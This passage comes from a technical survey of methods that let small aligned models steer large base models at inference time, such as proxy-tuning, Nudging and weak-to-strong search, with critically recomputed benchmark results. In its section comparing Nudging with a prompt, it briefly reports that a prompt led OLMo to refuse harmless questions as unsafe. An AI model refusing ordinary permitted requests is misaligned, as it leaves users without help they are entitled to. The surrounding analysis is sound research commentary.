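### Separating the scale of pretraining from the scale of tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning mainly to study what each stage of training contributes. The formula treats pretraining and fine-tuning separately, so they could combine pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another. Up-scaling adds a small model's tuning difference to a large base model, which is weak-to-strong guidance. Down-scaling, which adds a large model's tuning difference to a small base model, shows what tuning a larger model adds, but it has little practical use because anyone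 who can do this could run the large aligned model instead.

The experiments used the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had between 65 and 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and measured helpfulness by estimating the probability that a very critical user would be completely satisfied. On the scale below, 0 is the score of the small aligned model alone and 1 is that of the large aligned model.

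| Combination | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model, small model's tuning | 0.67 | about 0.3 |
| Small base model, large model's tuning | about 0.3 | 0.73 |

Factual accuracy depended mostly on the size of the base model, and helpfulness mostly on the size of the tuned model. This fits the first premise of the argument for guidance, that knowledge comes from pretraining. It's less encouraging for the third, that small and large aligned models make similar choices. If a small model's tuning were as good as a large one's, up-scaling would have raised helpfulness by more than 0.3.

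These averages are rough. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's error counts with those of human labelers. GPT-4 and the labelers agreed on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time, in a sample where GPT-4 found errors in about half the answers. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so GPT-4 was more accurate than the labelers, but its judgments were still noisy. Results also varied widely between model families. Two of the Falcon scores were −2.39 and −1.53, far worse than the small aligned model alone. The −2.39 can't have entered the averages unchanged, because the other scores aren't high enough to offset it.

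The conference version adds a test with objective scoring, the 164 Python programming problems of HumanEval. The large base model solved 20.7% of them without guidance and 22.0% with the 7-billion-parameter guide. Llama-2-7b-chat alone solved 12.8%, and the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 28.0%. The guide therefore closed only 18% of the gap between the base and directly tuned models, which amounts to about two more problems solved.

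The researchers got more out of the same models by rearranging the formula:

new logits = guide's logits + (large base model's logits − untuned twin's logits)

The sum is the same, but the difference in parentheses is now the effect of larger-scale pretraining. Multiplying that difference by 1.5 raised the HumanEval score to 25.6%, which closed 67% of the gap. On the ELI5 questions, larger multipliers reduced factual errors but made the answers somewhat less helpful, though they were still more helpful than the guide's own.

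Because the tuning difference is separate from the base model, an operator can combine several. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then blended the two differences in varying proportions while the model was running. This let them adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Adding the blend to the 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off than using the small model alone. An operator could therefore make the same large model more cautious for one group of users than for another, but anyone who controls the software could just as easily reduce the weight given to harmlessness.

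### Proxy-tuning Llama-2

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks. They guided Llama-2-70B with Llama-2-7b-chat, using Llama-2-7B as the untuned counterpart, and compared the result with the directly tuned Llama-2-70b-chat. They report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88.1% of the gap between the base and tuned 70B models. They don't give the share for each benchmark, so the last column below is calculated from their scores. Its average is 87.3%, slightly below their figure.

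| Benchmark | Base 70B | 7B guide alone | Guided 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

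AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests, and the score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. Guidance worked almost as well as direct tuning. But the base model scored only 3.7%, which shows how much this test depends on answering like an assistant, and the small guide alone closes 91% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one.

The math problems require more from the large model, and guidance closed only about half the gap to direct tuning. Guided Llama-2-70B solved more problems than the guide did, so the larger model contributed something, but the guided model still scored almost 20 points below the directly tuned one. With the 13-billion-parameter base model, the guided score was lower, at 26.4%, but guidance closed more of the gap, 77%.

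ToxiGen gives a model a list of hateful statements about a group of people to continue. According to an automated classifier, the base model wrote toxic text 67.4% of the time and the guided model never did. The guided Llama-2-13B, for instance, refused to promote such beliefs. The small model also wrote no toxic text on its own, so the test shows that guidance can transfer a refusal the small model already makes reliably, but not what would happen with requests it handles badly.

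On open-ended TruthfulQA, the guided model's answers were truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it learned in pretraining, which guidance leaves intact. This is plausible, but the 7-billion-parameter guide also beat the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model on this test, so the 121% partly reflects a weak baseline.

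Calculated the same way, the guide alone closes an average of 76% of the gap across the five tests. For someone who already has the guide, adding the large model, which is ten times its size, closes only about 11 points more. That gain comes from every test except ToxiGen, where there was no room to improve.

The guide also benefited from its prompt. In these experiments, it received each question in the chat format it was trained on, while the base model and the twin received plain text. On TruthfulQA, the guide's prompt also included instructions to be honest, safe and respectful. The comparison with the directly tuned model is fair because that model received the same instructions, but the difference between the guide and the twin reflected the instructions as well as the training.

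Liu and colleagues set α to 1 in their main experiments but varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Answers became more truthful as α increased, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance led the model to decline more questions. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) notes that this kind of arithmetic fixes α before the model starts writing, and proposes adjusting the strength dynamically.

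Proxy-tuning can pass on more than general alignment. Liu and colleagues also used it with guides trained for programming or for a single task. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* later applied it to newer models, and Llama-3.1-8B guided by a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model consistently outperformed both the base model and the guide. This required a way around the models' different vocabularies, because plain logit arithmetic works only if all three models share the same list of tokens.

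### What it costs

Logit arithmetic runs three models for every token. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 512-token answer took 56 seconds from Llama-2-70b-chat and 88 seconds from the guided base model. Across several prompt and answer lengths, the guided model took about 1.5 times as long as the chat model at 70 billion parameters and 2.4 times as long at 13 billion, where the two small models together are slightly larger than the model they guide. Running the three models at the same time on three chips, instead of one after another, almost eliminated the delay, but the extra chips add to the operator's costs.

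Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them all at once. The guide drafted the text, and the software used the full formula to decide which tokens to keep. This doesn't change the quality of the output. With eight-token drafts, speed on everyday requests rose from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for a 70-billion-parameter model running normally. But a directly tuned model could also use speculative decoding, so guidance isn't really faster.

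The operator must also be able to see the large model's output probabilities, which companies often restrict when a model's weights aren't public. For *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues could see only the 100 most likely tokens from GPT-3 Ada, a small commercial model, but this was enough to cut the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface later showed Liu and colleagues only the top five tokens and didn't let them extend a partly written answer, so they could guide only single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. Using a guide trained on recent news articles, they raised accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%. The operator also needs the guide's untuned twin, which not every developer releases.

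*Proxy OPD* (2026) changes the large model instead of steering it at inference time. It trains the large model on the difference between two small ones, which are not needed afterward. This raised Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score from 30.6 to 56.3 with a 4-billion-parameter guide and to 45.1 with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Ordinary distillation, which trains the large model to match the guide's own predictions, reached 54.3 and 47.7, so using the difference was better only with the larger guide. The larger guide also gave better results in math, but the smaller one did best on code.

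Since alignment training changes only a few of the tokens a model writes, much of the computation spent running three models at every token is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues found that guidance changed the base model's top choice at only 13.5% of token positions on GSM8K and 24.6% on ToxiGen, mostly near the start of an answer. At the other positions, greedy decoding would have picked the same token without the small models. Guiding only the first few tokens wasn't enough, though, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

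## Can a small model write only the tokens that matter?

The small model can write a few of the tokens itself and leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. This takes less compute than logit arithmetic, but the software needs a rule for when to switch between the two models.

### How Nudging works

Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, switches according to the base model's own confidence. It needs only two models, since it has no use for the guide's untuned twin. To write an answer, the software repeats these steps:

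1. The base model reads the question and the answer so far, and the software checks the probability of its top token.
2. If that probability is at or above a threshold, the software adds the token to the answer and returns to step 1.
3. If the probability is below the threshold, the guide reads the question and the answer so far, in its usual chat format, and writes up to 16 more tokens.
4. The software keeps only the first word of the guide's text and returns to step 1.

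The guide supplies a whole word rather than a single token, because a token can be only part of a word. When the guide wrote only the token "Sure" at the start of a math answer, Llama-2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Using whole words also lets the method combine models that split text into tokens differently.

The software uses the guide's extra tokens to help determine when to stop. If the guide ends its answer within the 16 tokens, the software adds everything the guide wrote and stops. Base models need this because they often continue past the end of an answer. The software also stops at 512 tokens, or if the guide produces the same word three times in a row. If the base model repeats a long passage that is already in the answer, the software discards the repetition and runs the guide.

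One of the paper's examples asks how many students missed out if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team and 26 got called back. Llama-2-70b alone immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. In the nudged version, the base model's confidence is low at the start, so the guide, Llama-2-13b-chat, writes "Sure," and then "I'd". The base model continues the sentence with an offer to help. When its confidence drops again, the guide adds "So, let's", and the base model starts to reason step by step and reaches the correct answer, 17. The words that Fei and colleagues attribute to the guide contain no arithmetic, so the guide seems to have helped by getting the base model to write out its working.

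The threshold is the method's main setting. Fei and colleagues used 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo because these values gave the best results, but scores were fairly stable between 0.2 and 0.5. The intervention rate was about 10% in most cases and 5% for Gemma-2. Most of the guide's words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "Here" and the numbers that open list items.

### Results on eleven benchmarks

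Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on three sets of math problems, five of commonsense questions, two of symbolic puzzles and the MMLU knowledge test. Each prompt contained a plain instruction and no worked examples. The table shows the average scores and the gap closed, calculated from those averages.

| | Llama-2 (7B guide, 70B base) | Gemma-2 (2B guide, 27B base) | OLMo (1B guide, 7B base) |
|---|---|---|---|
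| Base model alone | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Guide alone | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Nudged base model | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Directly tuned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |
| Gap closed by the guide alone | 38% | 70% | 23% |
| Gap closed by Nudging | 105% | 93% | 116% |

In all three families, the pair did much better than either of its members. It also did slightly better than the directly tuned model for Llama-2 and OLMo, but each of those leads depends on a single benchmark. For Llama-2 it is Coin Flip, which describes people flipping or not flipping a coin and asks which way up it ends. The large aligned models often replied that the chance was 50%, as if someone had tossed the coin. Nudged Llama-2 scored 57.4% and the directly tuned model 38.3%. Without Coin Flip, the directly tuned Llama-2 has the higher average, 58.6% to 57.9%, and the directly tuned Gemma-2's lead grows from about 4 points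 to about 8. For OLMo the benchmark is MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems on which the nudged model scored 71.1% and the directly tuned model 32.8%. Nudging therefore comes close to direct tuning on these tests, but the averages are poor evidence that it is better.

The base scores are misleadingly low, because a base model given only an instruction often fails to answer in the required form. For instance, Gemma-2-27b responded to a problem about sharing cherries by listing eight steps and working through them correctly, but it reached the length limit before giving the answer. Llama-2-70b often answered the question and then wrote new ones. On the math tests, the scoring software took the last number in the response, so a correct answer followed by an invented question could count as wrong.

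Worked examples in the prompt remove most of this problem. The untuned Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems in Fei and colleagues' tests. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave the same model four worked examples, and it solved 82.6%. That is more than the nudged model's 74.6% without examples and close to the directly tuned model's 85.4%. The test conditions weren't identical, but a 76-point difference can hardly come from anything except the prompt. Much of the gap that Nudging closes therefore comes from the base model failing to present answers it can already find.

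Comparing the pair with the guide alone is more informative, since the guide already answers in the right form. The pair outscored the guide by 15.4 points for Llama-2, 14.6 for Gemma-2 and 9.5 for OLMo. These gains are substantial but vary by task. On MultiArith, nudged Gemma-2-27b scored 92.2%, the same as its 2-billion-parameter guide alone. Guidance can also lower the base model's score. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) tested the same kind of confidence rule on other pairs and found this in several combinations of models and tasks.

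### Can a prompt do the same?

Prompting needs no second model, so any form of guidance has to beat it. Fei and colleagues compared Nudging with Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt, which includes three example answers. They tested both on the eleven benchmarks and on a collection of open-ended requests, for which GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
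| Benchmarks, prompt with three examples | 46.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Benchmarks, Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Open-ended requests, prompt with three examples | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| Open-ended requests, Nudging | 4.24 | 4.41 | 3.28 |

On open-ended requests, the prompt was slightly better for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and Nudging was slightly better for OLMo. Someone who only wants a large base model to chat like an assistant may therefore not need a guide.

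Nudging clearly beat the prompt overall, but not on every benchmark. With Llama-2, the prompt scored higher on MMLU (63.9% to 57.4%) and on a set of science questions (81.2% to 75.9%). It also led on both with Gemma-2, by smaller margins. The prompt did worst on the symbolic puzzles. It scored 9.2% on Coin Flip with either model, and on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words it scored 8.7% with Llama-2, while Nudging scored 38.7%. Without those two puzzles, Nudging's lead falls from about 11 points to 5 for Llama-2 and from about 10 to 6 for Gemma-2.

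OLMo scored low for a different reason. The prompt led it to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and it got every Coin Flip question wrong. A fixed prompt that suits one model can cause serious errors in another, whereas a guide adapts to each question.

However, Lin and colleagues wrote this prompt for general conversation, and it's a weak baseline on specialized tasks. Gemma-2-27b scored 70.2% on GSM8K with it, well below the 82.6% that Song and colleagues got with four worked math problems. An operator who knows the task in advance can often write such examples. Nudging's advantage is greatest when the operator doesn't know what users will ask, or when nobody has found a prompt that works for the model.

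### Nudging and proxy-tuning compared

Fei and colleagues also ran proxy-tuning on 200 questions from each benchmark. Nudging averaged 58.0 to proxy-tuning's 53.2 with Llama-2, 70.9 to 61.2 with Gemma-2, and 42.0 to 36.3 with OLMo. But they used a cut-down version of proxy-tuning that could choose only tokens in the top 100 of all three models. This version still beat Nudging on all three math tests with Gemma-2, including GSM8K, where it scored 78.5% to Nudging's 76.5%. Nudging's overall lead with Gemma-2 came partly from the last-letter puzzle, where it scored 86.0% and proxy-tuning scored 25.3%. Without that puzzle, the lead shrinks from 9.7 points to 4.6.

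Nudging seems to be modestly faster than proxy-tuning. In a test on 100 GSM8K problems, Nudging took 286 seconds and proxy-tuning took 5,330, almost 19 times as long. But each request in that test made a model process the whole text again, and proxy-tuning made a request to every model for every token. Normal software caches the results of earlier processing, so each new token takes much less computation. With caching, the nudged Llama-2-70b ran at 0.87 times the speed of the base model alone, so an answer of the same length took about 15% longer. Liu and colleagues reported that proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 times as long as running the chat model of that size. These last two measurements come from different machines, so the comparison is rough.

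Nudging also requires less access to a commercial provider's model than proxy-tuning does. It needs only the top token's probability, while proxy-tuning needs the probabilities of many more tokens, and most providers reveal no more than five. The provider must still let the operator extend a partly written answer.

To reduce the number of requests, the version of Nudging that works through a provider has the base model write 16 tokens at a time, then discards everything from the first uncertain token onward. On open-ended requests, this wasted 47.5% of the tokens Gemma-2 produced, 73.3% of Llama-2's and 76.0% of OLMo's. Fei and colleagues estimate that this can add up to three times the normal cost of running the base model, an expense for anyone who pays by the token.

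### Letting the guide write the opening

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated the Nudging procedure with Llama-3-8B-Instruct guiding a 70-billion-parameter base model and found that most interventions came early in the answer. So perhaps the guide could write only the beginning and leave the large model to finish. It's hard to know how long that beginning should be, since guiding only the first few tokens wasn't enough in Liu and colleagues' tests.

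Song and colleagues first tested how much an answer's opening matters. They took over 700 requests with good answers, kept the first 100 tokens of each answer, and had the base model write nine alternative openings of the same length. The base model assigned the good opening only about as much probability as its own, but a reward model tended to give higher scores to full answers that began with the good opening. The base model also predicted the rest of the good answer much better when given its opening, with the largest improvement in the first few tokens.

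Their method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, has the guide draft an answer of up to 512 tokens. The large model reads the draft and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The software then finds the first place where the average over six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8, cuts the draft there and has the large model write the rest. The average is a geometric mean:

average = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>6</sub>)<sup>1/6</sup>

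where each *p* is the large model's probability for one of the guide's tokens. If five of the tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the sixth 0.4, the average is 0.79, so the guide's text continues. Averaging prevents a single predictable word, such as the second half of a name, from triggering the switch.

Like Nudging, the method switches models based on the large model's confidence, but it switches only once, from the guide to the large model. The guide often writes much more than a greeting before the switch. In 100 answers that Song and colleagues examined, the large model took over partway through the detailed answer in 57 and during the discussion of the question in 33.

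The guide was Pilot-3B, a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that Song and colleagues trained further on 31,398 requests chosen to teach helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The requests included no math or coding tasks. The table below gives results on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt, and the HumanEval programming problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length.

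| | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, base model | 2.45 | 2.48 | 3.33 |
| AlpacaEval 2, URIAL prompt | 7.79 | 9.82 | 9.00 |
| AlpacaEval 2, guided | 20.13 | 23.65 | 23.32 |
| GSM8K, base model | 82.18 | 82.34 | 82.56 |
| GSM8K, guided | 82.18 | 82.49 | 85.52 |
| HumanEval, base model | 54.27 | 51.83 | 62.80 |
| HumanEval, guided | 56.10 | 53.05 | 65.85 |

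Guidance did far better than the URIAL prompt on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Nudging had about matched that prompt on open-ended requests. Guidance also caused no loss on math or coding. The HumanEval gains were only two to five problems out of 164, so "no loss" is a safer conclusion than "improvement". By contrast, training Pilot-3B for better conversation had reduced its own math and coding scores. The large model avoided this loss because its weights didn't change and it took over early on such tasks.

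It's harder to tell how much the large model added to the AlpacaEval scores. Song and colleagues don't compare the pair with a directly tuned large model on this test, so we can't calculate gap closed. Scores rose sharply when they raised the threshold or averaged over more tokens, and both changes let the guide write more of the answer. But with Gemma-2 models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain from guidance grew with the size of the base model, so the large model seems to contribute something beyond copying the guide's style.

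The guide's training answers also came partly from large aligned models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and the directly tuned Gemma-2-27b. The untuned version of Gemma-2-27b is one of the base models in the table. When Song and colleagues used the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the guide instead, AlpacaEval scores still improved, but by less. The larger gains therefore depend on large models that other people have already aligned.

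Because the handover is final, the guide can't help later in the answer. Pilot-3B solved 77.3% of GSM8K problems by itself, and Gemma-2-2B solved 33.6%. Together they solved only 39.1%, because the weaker Gemma model took over early and did most of the reasoning. The method relies on the large model being better at the task than the guide, which was true of the 27- and 70-billion-parameter models.

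Weak-to-Strong Decoding adds almost no time. On 20 requests, it took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long per token as the base model alone. The large model can process all of a draft's tokens at once, which is much faster than writing them.

### Drafting tokens for the large model to check

Speculative sampling, the drafting method that Mitchell and colleagues used to speed up logit arithmetic, normally gives the small model no influence on the result. The software accepts each drafted token with probability

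min(1, large model's probability / small model's probability)

and replaces rejected tokens in a way that exactly restores the large model's own probabilities. An aligned small model would therefore just waste effort. With OPT-6.7B as the large model, 33% of the drafted tokens passed when the small model was untuned and only 8% when it was aligned.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, changed the acceptance rule so that the guide's preferences survive. The guide drafts the tokens, but the software compares the large model with the guide's twin:

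min(1, large model's probability / twin's probability)

If the software rejects a token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to

guide's probability × (large model's probability / twin's probability − 1)

and treats negative values as zero. The twin here is not a plain base model. It is the small model after training on people's preferred answers but before it learned to favor those answers over rejected ones.

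Li and colleagues present a proof that this gives the ideal result of RLHF, which would be the large model's probability multiplied by guide ÷ twin, as in logit arithmetic. But they treat these products as if they already added up to 1, which generally isn't true. In the earlier egg example, the products for "Place", "Eggs" and "How" were 0.60, 0.18 and 0.10, which add up to 0.88, and rescaling them gave 68%, 20% and 11%. Under the new acceptance rule, the software accepts "Place" 80% of the time and the other two words always. "Eggs" is the only word the large model favors more than the twin does, so it replaces every rejected token. The final probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The rule still steers strongly away from "How", which the large model alone would have written half the time, but it only approximates the formula.

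Li and colleagues tested their method on requests from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a separate reward model scored the answers. They compared it with best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one that a small reward model scores highest. N was 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for the OPT models. The table shows the average score, with seconds per answer in parentheses.

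| | Llama-3-8B (0.5B guide) | OPT-6.7B (125M guide) | OPT-13B (350M guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 5.63 (6.5) | 3.21 (5.5) | 3.13 (9.5) |
| Standard speculative sampling | 5.74 (7.6) | 2.00 (3.1) | 3.85 (14.9) |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 (58.0) | 3.28 (22.7) | 3.49 (69.4) |
| New acceptance rule | 6.14 (10.7) | 3.88 (7.8) | 4.06 (13.6) |

The new rule improved on the large model alone in every case and took far less time than best-of-N, although best-of-N scored higher on Llama-3-8B. However, these are single runs, and they seem unreliable. Standard speculative sampling should reproduce the large model's behavior, so the first two rows should match, but for the OPT models they differ by 1.21 and 0.72 points, about as much as the new rule's gains of 0.67 and 0.93. The Llama-3 result is more credible because the first two rows differ by only 0.11 points there, while the new rule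 gained 0.51.

The guides themselves scored poorly on the same reward model. Preference training left both OPT guides with lower scores than their twins. It raised the score of the guide for Llama-3-8B from 3.49 to 3.75, but the same small model had scored 4.29 before any of this training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a well-aligned guide and that they can't easily check whether they have one.

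They also report that guided Llama-3-8B scored 6.14, beating two versions of the model that other developers had tuned directly, which scored 4.85 and 5.62. But neither of those versions improved on the untuned model's score of 5.63, so the comparison doesn't show that guidance can replace good direct tuning.

### Intervening only when the guide is certain

Nudging brings in the guide when the large model's confidence is low, regardless of the guide's own confidence. The guide's confidence may well be low too, and Fei and colleagues suggest that a better rule might use information from the guide. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule with a very different guide, a network of only 4 million parameters that writes no text. It reads the large model's internal state and accepts or rejects the token the large model proposes. If it rejects the token,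 the software tries the next most likely one.

An existing system, MARA, consults this guide at every token. Zhu and colleagues found that the guide was usually close to undecided, giving accept and reject nearly equal probability. They therefore measured its certainty as

*C* = log 2 − *H*

where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the verdict. *C* is zero when the two verdicts are equally likely. Using natural logarithms, it rises to about 0.37 when the guide gives one of them 90%, and to 0.69 when the guide has no doubt.

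The software multiplies *C* by a score for how rare the proposed token is in ordinary documents, so "trafficking" gets a much higher weight than "the". It follows the guide only if the result is high compared with the average for the previous ten tokens. Depending on the model and the test, the software followed the guide for 27% to 67% of tokens, far more often than in Nudging.

Zhu and colleagues compared selective guidance with constant guidance on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All five had already had instruction tuning, so the results don't show whether a guide can align a base model. Automated judges scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer won only if it was better on both. Selective guidance won more often than it lost, by an average of 4.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 5.6 on another set of general requests. On three sets of harmful or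 sensitive requests, the average margin ranged from 3.4 to 6.9 points.

These averages don't show how much the results differed between models. With the three Mistral models, selective guidance made answers to the harmful or sensitive requests more helpful in all nine comparisons, but less harmless in eight of them. With the two Llama models, it improved harmlessness in five of six comparisons and usually helpfulness too. For some models, then, consulting the guide less often reduced the protection it provided. It also saved no time, because the large model does most of the computation and calculating certainty takes time too.

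Choosing the right tokens mattered, since selective guidance beat guidance at the same number of random positions by 6.0 to 12.2 points. But the guide's certainty was only part of the reason. In a test with six settings, a rule that used certainty alone beat constant guidance by 0 to 4.5 points, while a rule that also considered how rare the token was beat it by 4.5 to 11 points.

Other work from 2026 still relies on the large model's uncertainty. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared ways of deciding when to intervene and found the large model's entropy the most reliable, while rules based on a token's position worked only partly. Like Nudging, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) intervenes where the large model is uncertain, but it uses a reward model to improve the text there instead of having an aligned model write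 it.

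## Can a small model judge what the large model writes?

The small model can also guide the large one by choosing between answers the large model has written. People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to produce one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 4,087 takes a while, but checking that 61 × 67 works is quick. If the same is true of language models, the small model may be able to pick out the large model's best answer even if it could never write that answer itself.

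Judging an answer is no easier than writing one when both take the same knowledge. A model that doesn't know the safe dose of a drug can't tell which of two confident answers is right. Judges also rely on signs that usually go with quality, such as a friendly style. GPT-4o did this when it preferred a chatbot's wrong answers in the math test by Raghavendra and colleagues. Even a perfect judge can choose only from what the large model writes. If 5% of its answers to a question are good, 16 attempts will include a good one 56% of the time, but if only 0.1% are good, that falls to 1.6%.

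Most of the judges below measure how much alignment training raised the small model's probability of writing the same text. This is the log ratio, which can act as a reward, as the derivation of logit arithmetic showed. These judges don't check an answer by doing the multiplication, so they favor 61 × 67 over 61 × 69 only if training made the small model more likely to write the first relative to the second.

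### Choosing between chunks

Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues (a different Zhou from the one behind *LIMA*) call their method weak-to-strong search. It builds an answer in rounds:

1. The large model continues each unfinished answer in several different ways, adding a chunk of perhaps 30 tokens each time.
2. The guide and its untuned twin read every version, and the software calculates the log ratio of the whole answer so far.
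3. The software keeps the few versions with the highest log ratios and discards the rest.
4. When all the surviving answers are complete, the software returns the one with the highest log ratio.

Suppose the guide gives one version a log probability of −40 and the twin gives it −43. The log ratio is 3, so the guide is about 20 times as likely as the twin to write that text. Another version with log probabilities of −38 and −39 has a log ratio of 1 and is rejected, even though the guide is more likely to write it. The method favors text that alignment training made more likely, which isn't always the text the guide is most likely to write.

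If each chunk is as long as a full answer and only one answer is kept, the method becomes best-of-N. Shorter chunks let the software drop a bad answer before the large model has finished it. This works only if the score of an unfinished answer predicts how good the full answer will be.

The small pair takes only text as input, so the large model can have a different vocabulary. The operator doesn't need to see any of the large model's probabilities, so this method requires less access than Nudging. The large model only has to be able to continue a partly written answer.

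### What the search achieved

In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues guided base models with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They trained it to write positive movie reviews or summarize Reddit posts, then used it to guide larger GPT-2 models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B. A reward model scored the results in place of human raters. On summaries, the search beat both best-of-16 and logit arithmetic and nearly matched direct tuning. On movie reviews, logit arithmetic did better when the models shared a vocabulary and the researchers had chosen its strength carefully. They suggest that making a review positive takes only small changes, such as replacing "hate" with "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

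The harder test, AlpacaEval 2, used two 7-billion-parameter guides from other developers, Zephyr and Tulu 2. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Best-of-N used the same number of samples and the same log ratio as the search.

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.08 | 13.11 | 13.65 | 13.16 |
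| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.18 | 17.57 | 19.10 | 19.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 25.35 | 27.17 | 25.96 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.42 | 36.60 | 37.92 | 39.09 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.00 | 19.59 | 20.07 | 19.80 |

The guides alone scored 13.20 (Zephyr) and 9.46 (Tulu 2), so they improved models that were much better than themselves. The Tulu guide scored barely higher than its twin (9.46 to 9.03), although the gap was wider before the correction for length. Yet this pair gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct its largest gain, 4.67 points. The quality of a model's own answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge another model's.

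Part of the improvement comes from making several attempts. With the Zephyr pair, best-of-N raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by 2.18 points, while the search raised it by 3.50. With the Tulu pair, the gains were 1.54 and 4.67 points. Some of the differences between the two methods are small for a test of 805 prompts, but the search beat best-of-N in all ten comparisons.

All five large models could already follow instructions, so the AlpacaEval results don't show that a judge can align a base model. The twins had also been instruction-tuned, so the difference between guide and twin represents only the last stage of training, in which a model learns to favor the answers people prefer. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method would work with an ordinary base model as the twin. They also didn't put the large models through the guides' training, so there is no score for a directly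 tuned large model, which is needed to calculate gap closed.

The search costs more than ordinary generation because the large model writes text that the software throws away. The 70-billion-parameter models wrote four versions of every chunk, and the smaller models wrote 16. A model can write the versions in parallel, but the operator still has to pay for all of them.

### Scoring every possible next token

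A reward model normally scores finished answers, which makes it awkward to use while the large model is still writing. One earlier method, ARGS, scores unfinished answers, although its reward model was trained only on finished ones. Another, Transfer-Q, has the large model continue the answer from each of ten possible next tokens and scores the results. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found in *GenARM* that Transfer-Q took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens with 7-billion-parameter models, while their own method took 7.

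Their solution is to use a language model as the reward model. The reward for an answer *y* is the log probability that this model gives it, which is a sum over its tokens:

*r*(*y*) = log *π*<sub>r</sub>(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + log *π*<sub>r</sub>(*y*<sub>2</sub>) + …

where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and minimizes

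−log *σ*(*β*<sub>r</sub> × [*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)])

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and *β*<sub>r</sub> is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises above the rejected one's. After training for harmlessness on such pairs, the model gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in another, although nobody had labeled individual words.

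To write an answer, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities for each next token and rescales them:

new probability ∝ large model's probability × *π*<sub>r</sub><sup>1/*β*</sup>

A smaller *β* gives the guide more influence. The method resembles logit arithmetic, but it doesn't divide by the probabilities from the guide's untuned twin, so the operator runs two models instead of three.

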